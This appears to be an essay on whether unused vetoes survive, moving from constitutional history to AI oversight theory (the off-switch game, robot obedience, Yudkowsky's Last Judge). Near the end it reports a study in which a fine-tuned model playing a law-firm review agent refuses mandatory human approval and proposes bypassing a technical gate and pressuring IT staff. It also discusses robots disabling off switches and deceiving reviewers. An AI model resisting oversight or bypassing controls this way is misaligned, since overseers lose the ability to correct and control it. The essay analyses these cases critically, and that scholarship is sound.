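Abolition is easy to recognise. The other two look the same until somebody tries to use the power, so it helps to have signs to look for beforehand, and the constitutional lawyer Richard Albert proposes some. His definition of desuetude, quoted in Dalwood's *Original Powers* (2024), requires political actors to knowingly leave a power unused for a long time and to repudiate it publicly. Albert's *Los métodos de la reforma informal* (2019) adds that a new, unwritten rule must replace the old one, and that officials must follow it because they think it binds them. A president who never vetoes anything because she likes every bill doesn't meet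 that test. Albert classes the Australian governor-general's power to dismiss a government as dormant, because its designers meant it for rare use.

Walter Bagehot's *The English Constitution* (1867) helps to explain why a lapsed power often stays in the text. Bagehot separated the dignified parts of a constitution, which win people's reverence, from the efficient parts, which govern. He thought the Queen belonged to the dignified part and would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament unanimously sent it to her. Her signature was still useful because it helped people accept laws that others had made. Ben Green sees a similar effect in human oversight of government algorithms, but he objects to it because he thinks the official's signature makes people accept tools they ought to question.

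### Royal assent in Britain

A British bill becomes law only when the monarch assents to it. According to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*, the last refusal came in 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill to settle the militia in Scotland. Her ministers advised her to refuse because they had just heard that a French fleet was bringing a rival claimant to the throne to Scotland, so she was not overruling her own government. UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* describes assent today as a formality, though the monarch still has the right to refuse.

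The royal veto still mattered after its last use in 1708. In 1801 William Pitt resigned as prime minister because George III would not accept his plan to let Catholics sit in Parliament. No bill reached the king, but his known opposition was enough to stop the plan. This is anticipated reaction, and it means that a veto can keep mattering for a century or more after it was last used.

The monarch's influence faded as ministers came to depend on the House of Commons instead of the Crown. A king who rejected a bill would have lost the ministers who supported it, and could not easily have found others whom the Commons would accept. Disuse may have strengthened the expectation that he would always sign, but it was not the original cause.

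It is less clear that the power has lapsed for ministers. In 2019 British lawyers disagreed about whether ministers could advise the Queen to refuse assent to a Brexit bill that Parliament had passed against the government's wishes. Ministers didn't try, and she gave her assent. A veto can evidently be dead for the person who formally holds it while lawyers still disagree about whether others could use it through that person.

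### Canada's power over provincial laws

Canada's constitution lets the federal cabinet annul, or "disallow", a provincial law within a year of receiving it. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Disallowance* counts 112 uses. The grounds included conflict with federal policy and with "reason, justice and natural equity", so a law did not have to be invalid to be disallowed. Dalwood gives a total of 121, but the breakdown she quotes adds up to 112: 65 laws from 1867 to 1896, 31 from 1896 to 1920, and 16 from 1920 to 1943.

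The federal power to disallow provincial laws seemed to be falling out of use long before it was last used. In *Disallowance of Provincial Acts, Reservation of Provincial Bills, and Refusal of Assent*, Eugene Forsey recalled that people widely assumed it was becoming obsolete, since no cabinet had used it since 1924. In March 1937 the justice minister, Ernest Lapointe, told the House of Commons that the government had not used it for many years. That August, the same government used it to annul three Alberta laws.

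Alberta's new Social Credit government had passed the laws to bring banks under its control, although the constitution leaves banking to the federal Parliament. In 1938 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that the power to disallow was still valid. The federal cabinet last used it in 1943, against an Alberta law that restricted land purchases by "enemy aliens" and by Hutterites, a pacifist religious community.

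The Canadian government's power to disallow provincial laws came back into use in 1937 after 13 idle years. It has now gone unused for more than 80 years, and most Canadian scholars think it is dead. Albert argues that Canadians came to see the provinces as the federal government's equals, so a federal party would lose votes by annulling their laws. The federal government also found another way to challenge a provincial law, by asking the Supreme Court for an opinion on it. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Can the Federal Government Disallow Québec's 'Anti-Religious Symbols' Act?* traces the decline partly to earlier prime ministers, who chose not to disallow laws when courts could settle whether the province had the right to pass them.

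Dalwood disagrees that disallowance is dead. She wants the federal government to use it against provincial laws that restrict the rights of transgender people, especially where a province has invoked the "notwithstanding clause", which lets a legislature override some constitutional rights. In 1971 the federal government offered to give up disallowance as part of a constitutional deal, but it withdrew the offer after Quebec rejected the deal. The 1982 settlement left the power in place. Dalwood argues that politicians who knowingly kept a power cannot have repudiated it. She also objects to the idea of desuetude itself, because an old constitutional text gives people something to appeal to when current practice goes wrong.

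Her historical point is a difficulty for Albert, who says there can be no desuetude without repudiation. But keeping a power in the text doesn't show that anyone expected to use it. Negotiators might have left it alone because neither side cared enough to make it part of the bargain. Governments' later conduct is stronger evidence. Some people called for the disallowance of Quebec's 2019 law on religious symbols, and Dalwood made her own case in 2024, while a Saskatchewan law on pupils' names and pronouns was still within the one-year limit. The federal government let the deadline pass for both laws. Passing up these chances to use the power looks much more like conscious non-use than a decade without calls to use it does.

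Lieutenant-governors, who represent the Crown in the provinces, have a related power to "reserve" a bill, which means holding it back for the federal cabinet to decide on. Albert dates the last use to 1937, but the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* notes an unexpected one in 1961. The lieutenant-governor of Saskatchewan reserved a mining bill without consulting Ottawa, and the federal cabinet promptly approved it. Everyone agreed that he had the legal power, but he had misjudged whether its use would be welcome, and the cabinet treated it as a mistake to correct.

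### Luxembourg removes a veto

Until 2009, the Grand Duke of Luxembourg had to approve every law within three months of parliament's vote. Luxembourg's Chamber of Commerce observed that more than a century of practice had made his approval "automatic". *Projet de révision de l'article 34 de la Constitution* (2008), an opinion by the Conseil d'État, which advises on the country's bills, also called his role in making laws purely formal. But it confirmed that a law would lapse if he did not approve it in time.

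In early December 2008, Luxembourg's parliament was about to hold its second and final vote on a bill legalising euthanasia. On 1 December, Grand Duke Henri told the parties' representatives that he would not sign it, according to a chronology in the magazine *forum* (2015). On the evening of 2 December, Prime Minister Jean-Claude Juncker told the press that the Grand Duke had refused and that all the parties had agreed to change the constitution. The government tabled the amendment the next day (*forum*, 2019). JURIST's *Luxembourg parliament limits monarch's legislative role* (2008) reports that parliament passed it on first reading the following week by 56 votes to none, with one abstention.

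Deputies who agreed with Henri about euthanasia still voted to take away his veto, so the vote did not measure support for euthanasia. According to Agenzia SIR's *LUXEMBOURG*, Juncker opposed the euthanasia law but thought parliament should have the last word. The law had passed its first vote only narrowly, although *Luxembourg is to allow euthanasia from 1 April*, a medical news report, cites polls in which over 70 per cent of the public supported it.

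If the final vote on the euthanasia bill took place on 18 December, as scheduled, the three months ended on 18 March. The entry for Luxembourg in WIPO's *Constitution du Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2009) gives 16 March, two days earlier, as the date the amendment took effect. From then on the Grand Duke only promulgated laws, which means certifying them and ordering officials to carry them out. He promulgated the euthanasia law on that basis. He could have vetoed the amendment itself, but he agreed to sign it.

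This veto still had legal force. Parliament could not simply ignore him and had to amend the constitution, because the bill would have failed without his assent. But the veto had lost its political acceptance, so a determined majority could change the law to reflect that. Belgium faced the same problem in 1990, when King Baudouin refused to sign an abortion law. It treated him as temporarily unable to reign, and the law passed without his signature.

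Removal was also fairly easy in Luxembourg, where the Conseil d'État mentions that a 2003 reform had made the constitution easier to amend. Canada tried to delete its disused powers in 1971 and failed because one province objected to the wider deal. So whether a lapsed veto stays in the text may depend on how hard the text is to change, and its survival there is little evidence of its strength. Abolition isn't always final. Following another revision in 2023, a member's proposal before Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés would restore some of the Grand Duke's powers.

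### Three refusals that worked

In October 1975 the opposition used its control of the Australian Senate to hold up the budget of Gough Whitlam's Labor government, hoping to force an election. Whitlam refused to call one. On 11 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed him and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, as caretaker prime minister on condition that he call an election. The Senate passed the budget that afternoon. The House of Representatives voted no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr dissolved both houses, and Fraser won the December election by a landslide.

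Under section 64 of the Australian constitution, ministers hold office "during the pleasure of the Governor-General". Many people thought convention still obliged Kerr to follow Whitlam's advice, and this remains disputed. The election result may not be why the dismissal worked, because Kerr couldn't know it in advance, and earlier polls had shown that many voters disliked the Senate's tactics. On the day, he had another party ready to govern and officials who accepted his decision. He also sent the dispute to the voters within weeks, which made his action easier to accept than installing Fraser for a full term would have been. Kerr faced years of protest and left office early.

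Section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998 allows a British minister to stop a Scottish bill from being sent for royal assent. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that the bill changes the law on matters reserved to the British Parliament and would harm how that law works, or that it conflicts with defence or international obligations. The minister must also give reasons, and normally has four weeks to act. No minister used the power until January 2023, when the Scottish secretary, Alister Jack, blocked a bill that would have made it easier for people to change their legal sex.

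The Scottish Parliament had passed the bill by 86 votes to 39, so Jack was overruling a large elected majority. But he also belonged to an elected government, and polls suggested that more Scots opposed the bill's main changes than supported them. His veto was the first use of a power that had gone unused for almost 25 years, and it held. The Scottish government challenged it in court, lost in December 2023 and decided not to appeal.

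American grand juries offer the closest comparison to an outmatched reviewer. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members of the public, and at least 12 must agree before a prosecutor can bring a serious charge. Jurors normally hear only the prosecutor's evidence, with no judge or defence lawyer in the room, and they almost always approve the charge. Grand juries refused 11 times in 2010, according to official figures. Federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases that year, although many never went before a grand jury.

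In 2025, grand juries refused to indict often enough to make national news. In Washington, grand jurors refused three times to charge Sidney Reid with a felony for allegedly assaulting an FBI agent during an immigration arrest. Grand jurors there also refused to charge Sean Dunn with a felony for throwing a sandwich at a federal officer. Prosecutors then charged both with misdemeanours, which don't need a grand jury, and trial juries acquitted both. In December, grand juries in Virginia twice refused to revive charges against Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, after a judge dismissed the first indictment.

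These refusals may have become more common because prosecutors brought weaker cases, so they don't prove that jurors became more independent. Jurors may have been willing to refuse all along but had few occasions to, either because prosecutors mostly kept hopeless cases from them or because they rarely saw a case they disliked enough to reject.

### What made refusal possible

The table sets the attempts side by side.

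| Attempt | Idle beforehand | Who backed the refusal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada annuls Alberta's banking laws, 1937 | 13 years | An elected federal government | The refusal held, and the power stayed in use until 1943 |
| Saskatchewan's lieutenant-governor reserves a bill, 1961 | 24 years | Nobody in the federal cabinet | The cabinet approved the bill |
| Australia's governor-general dismisses a government, 1975 | Never used, 74 years | The opposition, then the voters | The government fell |
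| Luxembourg's Grand Duke declines to sign, 2008 | More than a century | No party in parliament | Parliament removed the power |
| A British minister blocks a Scottish bill, 2023 | Never used, about 24 years | An elected British government, then a court | The bill did not become law |
| Grand juries refuse charges, 2025 | Rarely used | In two cases, trial juries that later acquitted | Prosecutors tried again, brought lesser charges or gave up |

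Support best distinguishes the refusals that held from those that didn't. Where a refusal held, either someone with a democratic claim backed it or the people refusing were themselves members of the public. The Grand Duke and the lieutenant-governor had no such support. The refuser mainly needs allies who can act on the refusal. General public opinion matters less, since the Australian public's view was unclear when Kerr acted.

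A hereditary ruler can have such support. Liechtenstein's prince can veto laws, and about three-quarters of voters in a 2012 referendum rejected a proposal to limit that power.

*Legal clarity* matters less. The Grand Duke's and the lieutenant-governor's powers were clear, while Kerr's was disputed. Canada's Supreme Court confirmed the disallowance power in 1938, five years before it was last used. But a clear rule can settle the dispute once someone has used a veto. Jack could point to written conditions, and a judge could check whether he had met them.

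*The ability to judge the matter* can't explain the differences, because everyone in the table understood the matter well enough to judge it. Kerr, a former judge, could see that the budget had stalled, and he consulted the chief justice. Jack had government lawyers to study the bill. The sandwich incident was on video. Henri did not need expertise to know whether euthanasia offended his conscience.

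*The consequences of being wrong* include the harm a mistaken refusal does and what the refuser suffers for it. The harm is smaller when others can correct the mistake. Australian voters could have returned Whitlam to office in December, a court could have struck down Jack's order, and prosecutors can take a case to a second grand jury. Refusers can also suffer personally, as Kerr did when his reputation never recovered and Henri did when he lost his veto. Grand jurors meet in secret and return to private life afterwards, so they face almost none of the blame that discourages bail judges and welfare officers from departing from a recommendation.

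A refusal that is easy to correct can also achieve less. If a prosecutor can try three grand juries and then choose a lesser charge, one refusal mostly delays him.

### Does disuse kill a veto?

Premise 4 does not hold as a general rule. Nobody had any practice with the Australian and Scottish powers, which had never been used, yet both worked. Canada's power came back strongly after 13 years of disuse.

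Even where a veto lapsed, disuse was at most part of the cause. The British monarch stopped refusing because ministers answered to the Commons. Canada's cabinet stopped because annulling provincial laws became politically difficult and courts could do much of the same job. In both cases, the standing to refuse declined before the use of the veto did, or the two declined together. Albert's account does leave a role for disuse, because years of restraint create an expectation that later officials feel bound to respect. Disuse could plausibly end an already weakened power in this way, but only if people believe that a refusal would be wrong, and disuse alone doesn't create that belief.

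An unused veto loses credibility as occasions for refusal pass, so counting the years can be misleading. Suppose observers think a veto holder is equally likely to be someone who would refuse half of the proposals that deserve it or someone who would never refuse anything. If ten years go by without a bad proposal, they have no reason to change their estimate. If she approves five bad proposals in a row, the chance that she would ever refuse one falls from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. The Scottish power could survive 24 years without use because British governments had found few bills they wanted to block. Canada's power loses credibility each time a government chooses not to use it on an obvious target.

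This evidence has a selection problem. People remember an idle power because somebody eventually used it or a parliament publicly removed it. A veto that expired quietly has no clear end date and received no news coverage. Officials also tend to act when they expect to succeed, so the share of attempts that worked is probably higher than the share of idle powers that would work if tried. Kerr, for example, might not have dismissed Whitlam if Fraser had been unwilling to take office.

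A fairer test would start with a complete list of unused vetoes and follow them all. The Conseil d'État's 2008 opinion contains something close to this, listing six other European monarchies whose constitutions still required royal approval of laws: Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Spain, Monaco and Norway. Among these and Luxembourg, the two well-known recent refusals, in Belgium and Luxembourg, both failed to stop the law. This record is less hopeful than the table suggests, though it covers only monarchs, whose vetoes are the most likely to have lost their standing. The other monarchs may have stayed silent because they agreed with every law or because they knew what would happen if they refused one.

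### What carries over to a reviewer who knows less

Monarchs lost their vetoes because they lacked democratic standing. The parties objected to Henri deciding on euthanasia because he was unelected, and nobody told him that parliament understood the subject better than he did. The parties would have had the same objection even if he had been the country's leading expert on the care of dying patients.

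Few people deny that an ethics board has the right to refuse the cardiologist's protocol, but they may well think it has misunderstood her drugs. The board has one advantage over a king, because its standing doesn't depend on knowing more than she does. Grand jurors know less law than prosecutors, and people still accept their refusals because their job is to bring ordinary judgment to the case. But each sound trial the board blocks is a new reason to doubt it. The king didn't have this weakness, because his right to refuse a law was in doubt whether or not he was correct about it.

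The historical cases therefore provide almost no evidence about the skill part of premise 4. Kerr, Jack and the grand jurors could act without practice because they understood the matters before them. A radiologist who can no longer spot tumours won't regain that ability by looking up her legal powers. Similarly, a board that has forgotten how to read a protocol may have as much authority as ever to refuse studies, but refuse the wrong ones.

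The point about missed occasions also applies to expert reviewers, but their missed occasions are often harder to see. Everyone could see which provincial laws Canada chose not to annul, but outsiders often can't tell which protocols an ethics board should have refused. The board may therefore keep its standing while its skill declines, until a patient is harmed and an inquiry finds that the warning was in the protocol. Kings tended to lose their standing before their power, but an expert reviewer could easily lose power first, which would make the decline harder to notice.

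A veto also falls out of use when another body takes over its work, and this doesn't depend on democracy. Canada's federal government didn't need to annul a provincial law that the Supreme Court could strike down. If a hospital brought in an AI system to screen protocols for danger, its board would have less to refuse, and members might start to see safety as the system's job. Whether that matters depends on how independent the replacement is. The Supreme Court was separate from the provincial governments whose laws it judged, but a screening tool might come from the same supplier as the system that helped write the protocol, or miss the same dangers.

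The people whom a veto restrains may be able to change the rules. Correspondence chess can keep the human in charge because its rules define the human as the player, but a hospital or a government agency can rewrite its procedures when refusals become annoying. Luxembourg needed a constitutional amendment to remove a veto, which takes a two-thirds majority in parliament, and still passed it in under four months. A board that a hospital director can replace with a memo has much less protection, even if it has good reasons for refusing.

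Finally, it matters what happens if the reviewer does nothing. In Canada and Scotland, a bill or law survives unless somebody acts before a deadline, so an inattentive veto holder lets everything through. In Luxembourg, a law died unless the Grand Duke signed it. He and his predecessors apparently signed without thinking for a century, but he could also refuse simply by not signing. A reviewer who can't explain exactly what is wrong with a proposal would find that kind of refusal easier than one that required her to prove her case within four weeks.

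## What a less informed veto is still worth

When the cardiologist is a better judge of her drugs than the ethics board, whether the board should keep its veto depends on how much harm a bad approval does compared with a bad refusal. It also depends on whether the cardiologist, or an AI system in her place, will continue to share the board's goals.

### The case for letting it lapse

A reviewer who overrides a more accurate judge whenever they disagree makes decisions worse on average, if wrong approvals and wrong refusals do equal harm. The harm from an ethics board's wrong refusals is also hard to see. When the board refuses a sound trial, patients who would have benefited go without the drug, and no inquiry examines what happened to them. The victims of a harmful trial can be identified, so a board that fears criticism will tend to refuse too many trials.

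A veto that exists only on paper also gives the kind of false assurance that Green describes in human oversight of algorithms. Patients join the cardiologist's trial partly because they believe an independent board has looked for dangers. If it hasn't, they would be safer knowing that, because they could ask more questions or press for another safeguard, such as independent testing. Abolishing the veto would also make clear who was responsible for the decision.

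This is a good case against a board that approves protocols without reading them. But the point about false assurance favours openly abolishing the veto or repairing it, because a veto that has quietly lapsed still misleads people. The point about accuracy assumes that the stakes are equal, which is often far from true.

### Unequal stakes

Suppose a proposal is good with probability *p*, and approving a good one brings a gain of 1. Otherwise it is bad, and approving it brings a loss of *L*. The reviewer wrongly vetoes good proposals at rate *f* and catches bad ones at rate *d*. Her veto pays when the losses she prevents outweigh the gains she blocks:

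(1 − *p*)*dL* > *pf*

As a made-up example, let *p* = 0.99, *f* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.3. Of 10,000 proposals, 9,900 are good and 100 are bad. She vetoes 495 good ones and 30 bad ones, so 94 per cent of her vetoes are mistakes. Her vetoes lower the share of correct decisions from 99 per cent to about 94. They still leave people better off if *L* is more than 16.5, because the 30 losses they prevent then outweigh the 495 gains they block.

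So a veto can be well worth having even if premise 2 of the erosion argument is true and most of its overrides are mistakes. When *L* is between 16.5 and about 134, this rather poor reviewer does better than approving everything or refusing everything. Above that, refusing everything would be better still.

| Change to the example | *L* above which the veto beats approving everything |
|---|---|
| No change | 16.5 |
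| Only 90 per cent of proposals are good | 1.5 |
| 99.9 per cent of proposals are good | 166.5 |
| The reviewer catches only 10 per cent of bad proposals | 49.5 |
| She refuses only the clearest cases (*f* = 0.01, *d* = 0.2) | 5 |
| She refuses 5 per cent of good and bad proposals alike | 99 |

In the bottom row, the reviewer's refusals are random. They help only when the average proposal does more harm than good, and in that case she should refuse everything. A less informed veto is therefore worth having only if she can tell good proposals from bad ones at least a little, however high the stakes.

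The formula also treats a refusal as final. If the cardiologist can answer the board's objections and start six months late, a wrong veto might lose only a fifth of the trial's benefit, and the threshold in the original example falls from 16.5 to 3.3. The veto may also improve the proposals. If the share of bad ones would rise from 1 to 2 per cent without a reviewer, the veto is worth having once *L* is above about 3. The reviewer's time counts against the veto. At *L* = 20, the veto in the original example gains only about 0.01 per proposal, which justifies little time spent reading each one.

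*L* measures the loss relative to the gain, so we can't assume it is large. A drug trial can injure a few dozen people, but the drug might save thousands. A board that counts only the injuries will overestimate what its veto is worth.

### The off-switch game

A reviewee may be able to get around a veto, so it also matters whether it has any reason to accept one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that is considering an action worth *U* to a human. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, and it can:

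- act at once and bypass her, which yields *U*;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait while she either allows it or presses the off switch.

Suppose *U* is 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 0.4 on average. If the robot waits and the human never errs, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, which raises the average to 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human never errs, waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting. If it also thinks she might choose wrongly, it does better to bypass her.

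A human's veto can still be useful when she knows far less than the robot about everything else, as long as she can tell whether this action is good for her. If she sometimes gets that wrong, the robot has to weigh her mistakes against its own. If there are only two possible outcomes and the proposal is worth making on average, the robot's gain from waiting is (1 − *p*)*dL* − *pf*, the same stakes formula as before. A robot that shared the human's aims and knew these rates would accept her veto exactly when the veto was good for her.

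Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more detailed model of human error, in which the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/β</sup>). A larger β makes her choices more random. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting is

σ²*S* − |μ|*C*

*S* is how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with *U*, averaged over the robot's belief. *C* is the chance that she reverses what the robot would have done alone. If μ and β are both 1, waiting gains about 0.2 when σ is 2 but loses about 0.2 when σ is 0.5. Their example of a robot that shouldn't defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because the car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving properly.

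This model overstates the human's reliability, because in it she makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. In the model, a person who wrongly blocks 5 per cent of proposals worth 1 would stop practically every proposal worth −20. But for an ethics board reading a drug protocol, deadly side effects aren't necessarily easier to spot than mild ones.

Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Their game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot had another way to learn what she wants, it might disable the switch, learn her preferences that way, and then decide for itself. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human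 signals her preferences before the robot chooses. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch working only if it remains uncertain, and even then it might disable the switch.

### When disobedience pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from her orders over many rounds. In each round, it either obeys her latest order or does what it estimates she would prefer. The robot should always obey if she never errs, but if she does err, a robot with an accurate model of her can do better by sometimes disobeying. The more she errs, the more it eventually gains from disobeying, though it takes longer to learn from worse orders.

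In the long run, this robot follows only the orders that were right anyway. The human can keep giving orders, but they no longer affect what it does. This is the same outcome as in the erosion argument, but here it benefits her.

The result depends on the robot's model being right. Suppose a car judges routes by speed and fuel, but its owner also cares about a passenger who gets carsick. The car treats each order to slow down as a mistake, so it becomes more confident and less obedient than it should be. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out things the human cared about could do worse than one that always obeyed, but a robot whose model included irrelevant factors still did better.

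Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked whether each one fit its model. If many didn't fit, the robot kept obeying. This improved results when the model was missing something and did no harm otherwise. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

Deferring to a fallible human helps if the robot is really unsure what is good for her and she stops bad actions often enough to make up for the good ones she blocks. It can also help when the robot has no doubt, if its confidence comes from an incomplete model. The robot may not know that its model is incomplete, which is a good reason not to let the party under review decide when the veto applies.

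Both papers assume that the robot wants what is best for the human. A reviewed party with other aims has no such reason to accept the human's refusal, so someone else has to enforce it.

### The Last Judge

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) considers a veto over the whole future of humanity. It proposes an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act on the wishes they shared. Before irrevocably starting the AI, its programmers might appoint a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. The judge could not have designed this outcome and might struggle to understand it.

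Limiting her to a yes or no prevents her from redesigning the future to suit herself. This protection weakens if the programmers revise the AI after each "no" and ask again, because her refusals then shape the result. Each new request also gives her another chance to make a mistake. If she catches 90 per cent of bad outcomes and the programmers submit five bad ones in turn, there is a 41 per cent chance that she approves one of them.

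Yudkowsky objects mainly by asking, "should the past have a veto over the future?" An American from 1800 would be horrified by much of the year 2000. Yudkowsky thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and he expects any future in which morality has improved to contain something that would horrify people today. The judge is therefore likely to refuse good futures, and a final refusal could do humanity as much harm as a wrong approval. If a refusal only sends the programmers back to work, a mistaken one causes a delay, and the case for a judge is much stronger.

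He thought that the theory of safe AI might or might not turn out to require a judge, though his general rule, to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do, seems to favour checking. He also warned that a judge would be hard to set up safely, partly because people who saw the outcome might be tempted to meddle with it. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a web page by Yudkowsky last updated in 2023, recommends the plan only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal. Programmers that confident would probably be quick to blame a refusal on the judge.

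*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a veto might fail to stop a launch. If the judge kept refusing, sensible people might decide the check was faulty and launch without it, especially if they feared a rival was about to launch something worse. Reckless people might remove the check because they were sure their goal was right. The check might also fail to work. The post compares the judge to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver believes it makes every crash safe.

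The judge in the post is an idealised version of a person, derived by a computer, while Yudkowsky's essay describes an ordinary human. If the programmers derive the judge and the AI's goal by similar methods, both may contain the same mistaken assumption about what people are like, and the judge would then approve the error she was there to catch. An ordinary human judge would understand less, but her blind spots wouldn't come from the methods used to derive the AI's goal.

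### Does a good record make the veto unnecessary?

A reviewee that has been right for years can argue more simply that nobody has needed the veto. A good record does make a fallible veto less worthwhile, because it raises the estimate of *p*. But ruling out rare disasters takes a very long record. If 1,000 similar, independent proposals all turn out well, the true rate of bad ones could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, the reviewer in the original example should keep her veto if *L* is more than about 55.

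The record is much weaker evidence if the reviewee's aims can change. A company may retrain its AI system, or a new owner may want different things from it. In Sobel's model, a reviewee may also behave well only until betrayal is worth it. In each case, the reviewee made its past decisions with different aims or incentives. It also made them while somebody could refuse, so they don't show how it would behave once nobody could. A fixed checklist like the one in the bail study has no aims, so its record is a better guide as long as the defendants stay similar.

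*A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) gives an example of an AI system using its record this way. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.5-35B, on principles that told it to judge instructions instead of simply obeying them. In one test, it played a document-review agent at a fictional law firm, deciding which files the firm could withhold from the other side in a lawsuit as legally privileged. According to its instructions, junior lawyers checked about 2 per cent of its decisions each week and agreed with 99.1 per cent of those. The researchers made up the 99.1 per cent figure for the scenario, so it does not measure how well the system worked.

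Another AI model played a junior partner who suggested that a human approve every privilege decision. The system offered a trial on 500 documents. When the partner pressed it, it argued that 99.1 per cent agreement meant human review was "not meaningfully altering outcomes". It then said it would not comply if the firm made approval compulsory, and asked for a written extension of its autonomy. It also said it would flag urgent documents to bypass a technical gate and press the IT staff to allow this. An AI judge gave it 9 out of 10 for resistance, on a scale that deliberately ignores whether the resistance was justified.

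Part of its argument was reasonable. One of the firm's lawsuits involved 412,000 documents, and approving them all at a minute each would take nearly 7,000 hours. The partner's only reason was a colleague's remark at lunch. But 99.1 per cent agreement would still leave about 3,700 disputed decisions in a lawsuit that size, and one wrongly disclosed document could matter more than thousands of correct decisions.

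The agreement rate would also barely change if the system's aims changed. If it began to mishandle the ten most important documents, the rate would fall by less than 0.003 percentage points, and a random 2 per cent check would have only an 18 per cent chance of including any of the ten. Rather than check everything, the lawyers would do better to choose the most sensitive documents and approve those themselves. The bypass the system proposed would have let it choose which documents skipped approval.

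Del Pinal and colleagues printed this single transcript as a worked example, and the model's training encouraged it to stand its ground. It shows how an AI system can argue from its record, not how often systems do. Across the wider set of tests, models they trained to serve human authority gave up control more readily but were also more willing to help with harmful requests. A reviewee that accepts a veto can still be unsafe if the person holding the veto has bad intentions.

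A reviewer can treat her veto as insurance against a change in the reviewee's aims. Take the reviewer from the original example and let *L* be 10. While 99 per cent of proposals are good, her veto loses about 0.02 per proposal. If the reviewee's aims change and only 90 per cent are good, the veto gains about 0.26 per proposal. The veto is worth keeping if the chance that the aims have changed is more than about 7 per cent.

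This assumes that she still catches 30 per cent of bad proposals after the change. A reviewee trying to deceive her will design its proposals to get past her, and if it knows far more than she does, it may nearly always succeed. If she caught only 1 per cent of the bad proposals and still refused 5 per cent of the good ones, her veto would do more harm than good even after the change.
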